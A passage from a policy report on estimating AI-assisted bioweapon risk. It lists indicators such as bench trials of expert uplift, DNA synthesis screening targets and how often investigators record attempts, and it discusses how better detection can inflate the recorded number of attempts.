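| Help for trained people | Biologists with a model succeed more often, or sooner, in a bench trial | Experts' skill or number of tries |
| Rules on synthetic DNA | Official tests show that suppliers' checks work, or Congress changes who must make them | Chance of being stopped |
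| Developers' safeguards | Outside testers find that safeguards have become clearly stronger or weaker | Skill and chance of being stopped |
| Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab | Exercises or natural outbreaks show earlier detection or faster treatments | Chance of being stopped after a release, and deaths |
| Publicity about AI and weapons | Investigators document more serious attempts a year, after allowing for better detection | Number who try |

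Some of these signs will be found only if someone pays to look for them. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) suggests that AI companies could pool money for bench trials, or that government AI safety institutes could run them. Whoever runs a new trial also has to solve practical problems, such as how to teach novices to use an unfamiliar model well and how to find the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation.

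*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the DNA screening targets that the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio hopes will be met by 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or the machines to make it would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would correctly identify worrying sequences in realistic tests. Progress towards these targets would justify a higher estimate of the chance that an attempt is stopped. The targets are percentages of companies, so an analyst can't use them directly as the share of attempts that screening would prevent.

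The number of people who try will be the hardest figure to revise, because better detection raises the number of recorded cases much as an increase in attempts would. Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt and the authorities learn of one. If reports from AI companies raise that to three, the recorded number triples even though the number of attempts hasn't changed. Investigators could partly tell the two explanations apart by recording how each case was discovered. If cases police found by older methods also became more common, a real increase would be more likely.
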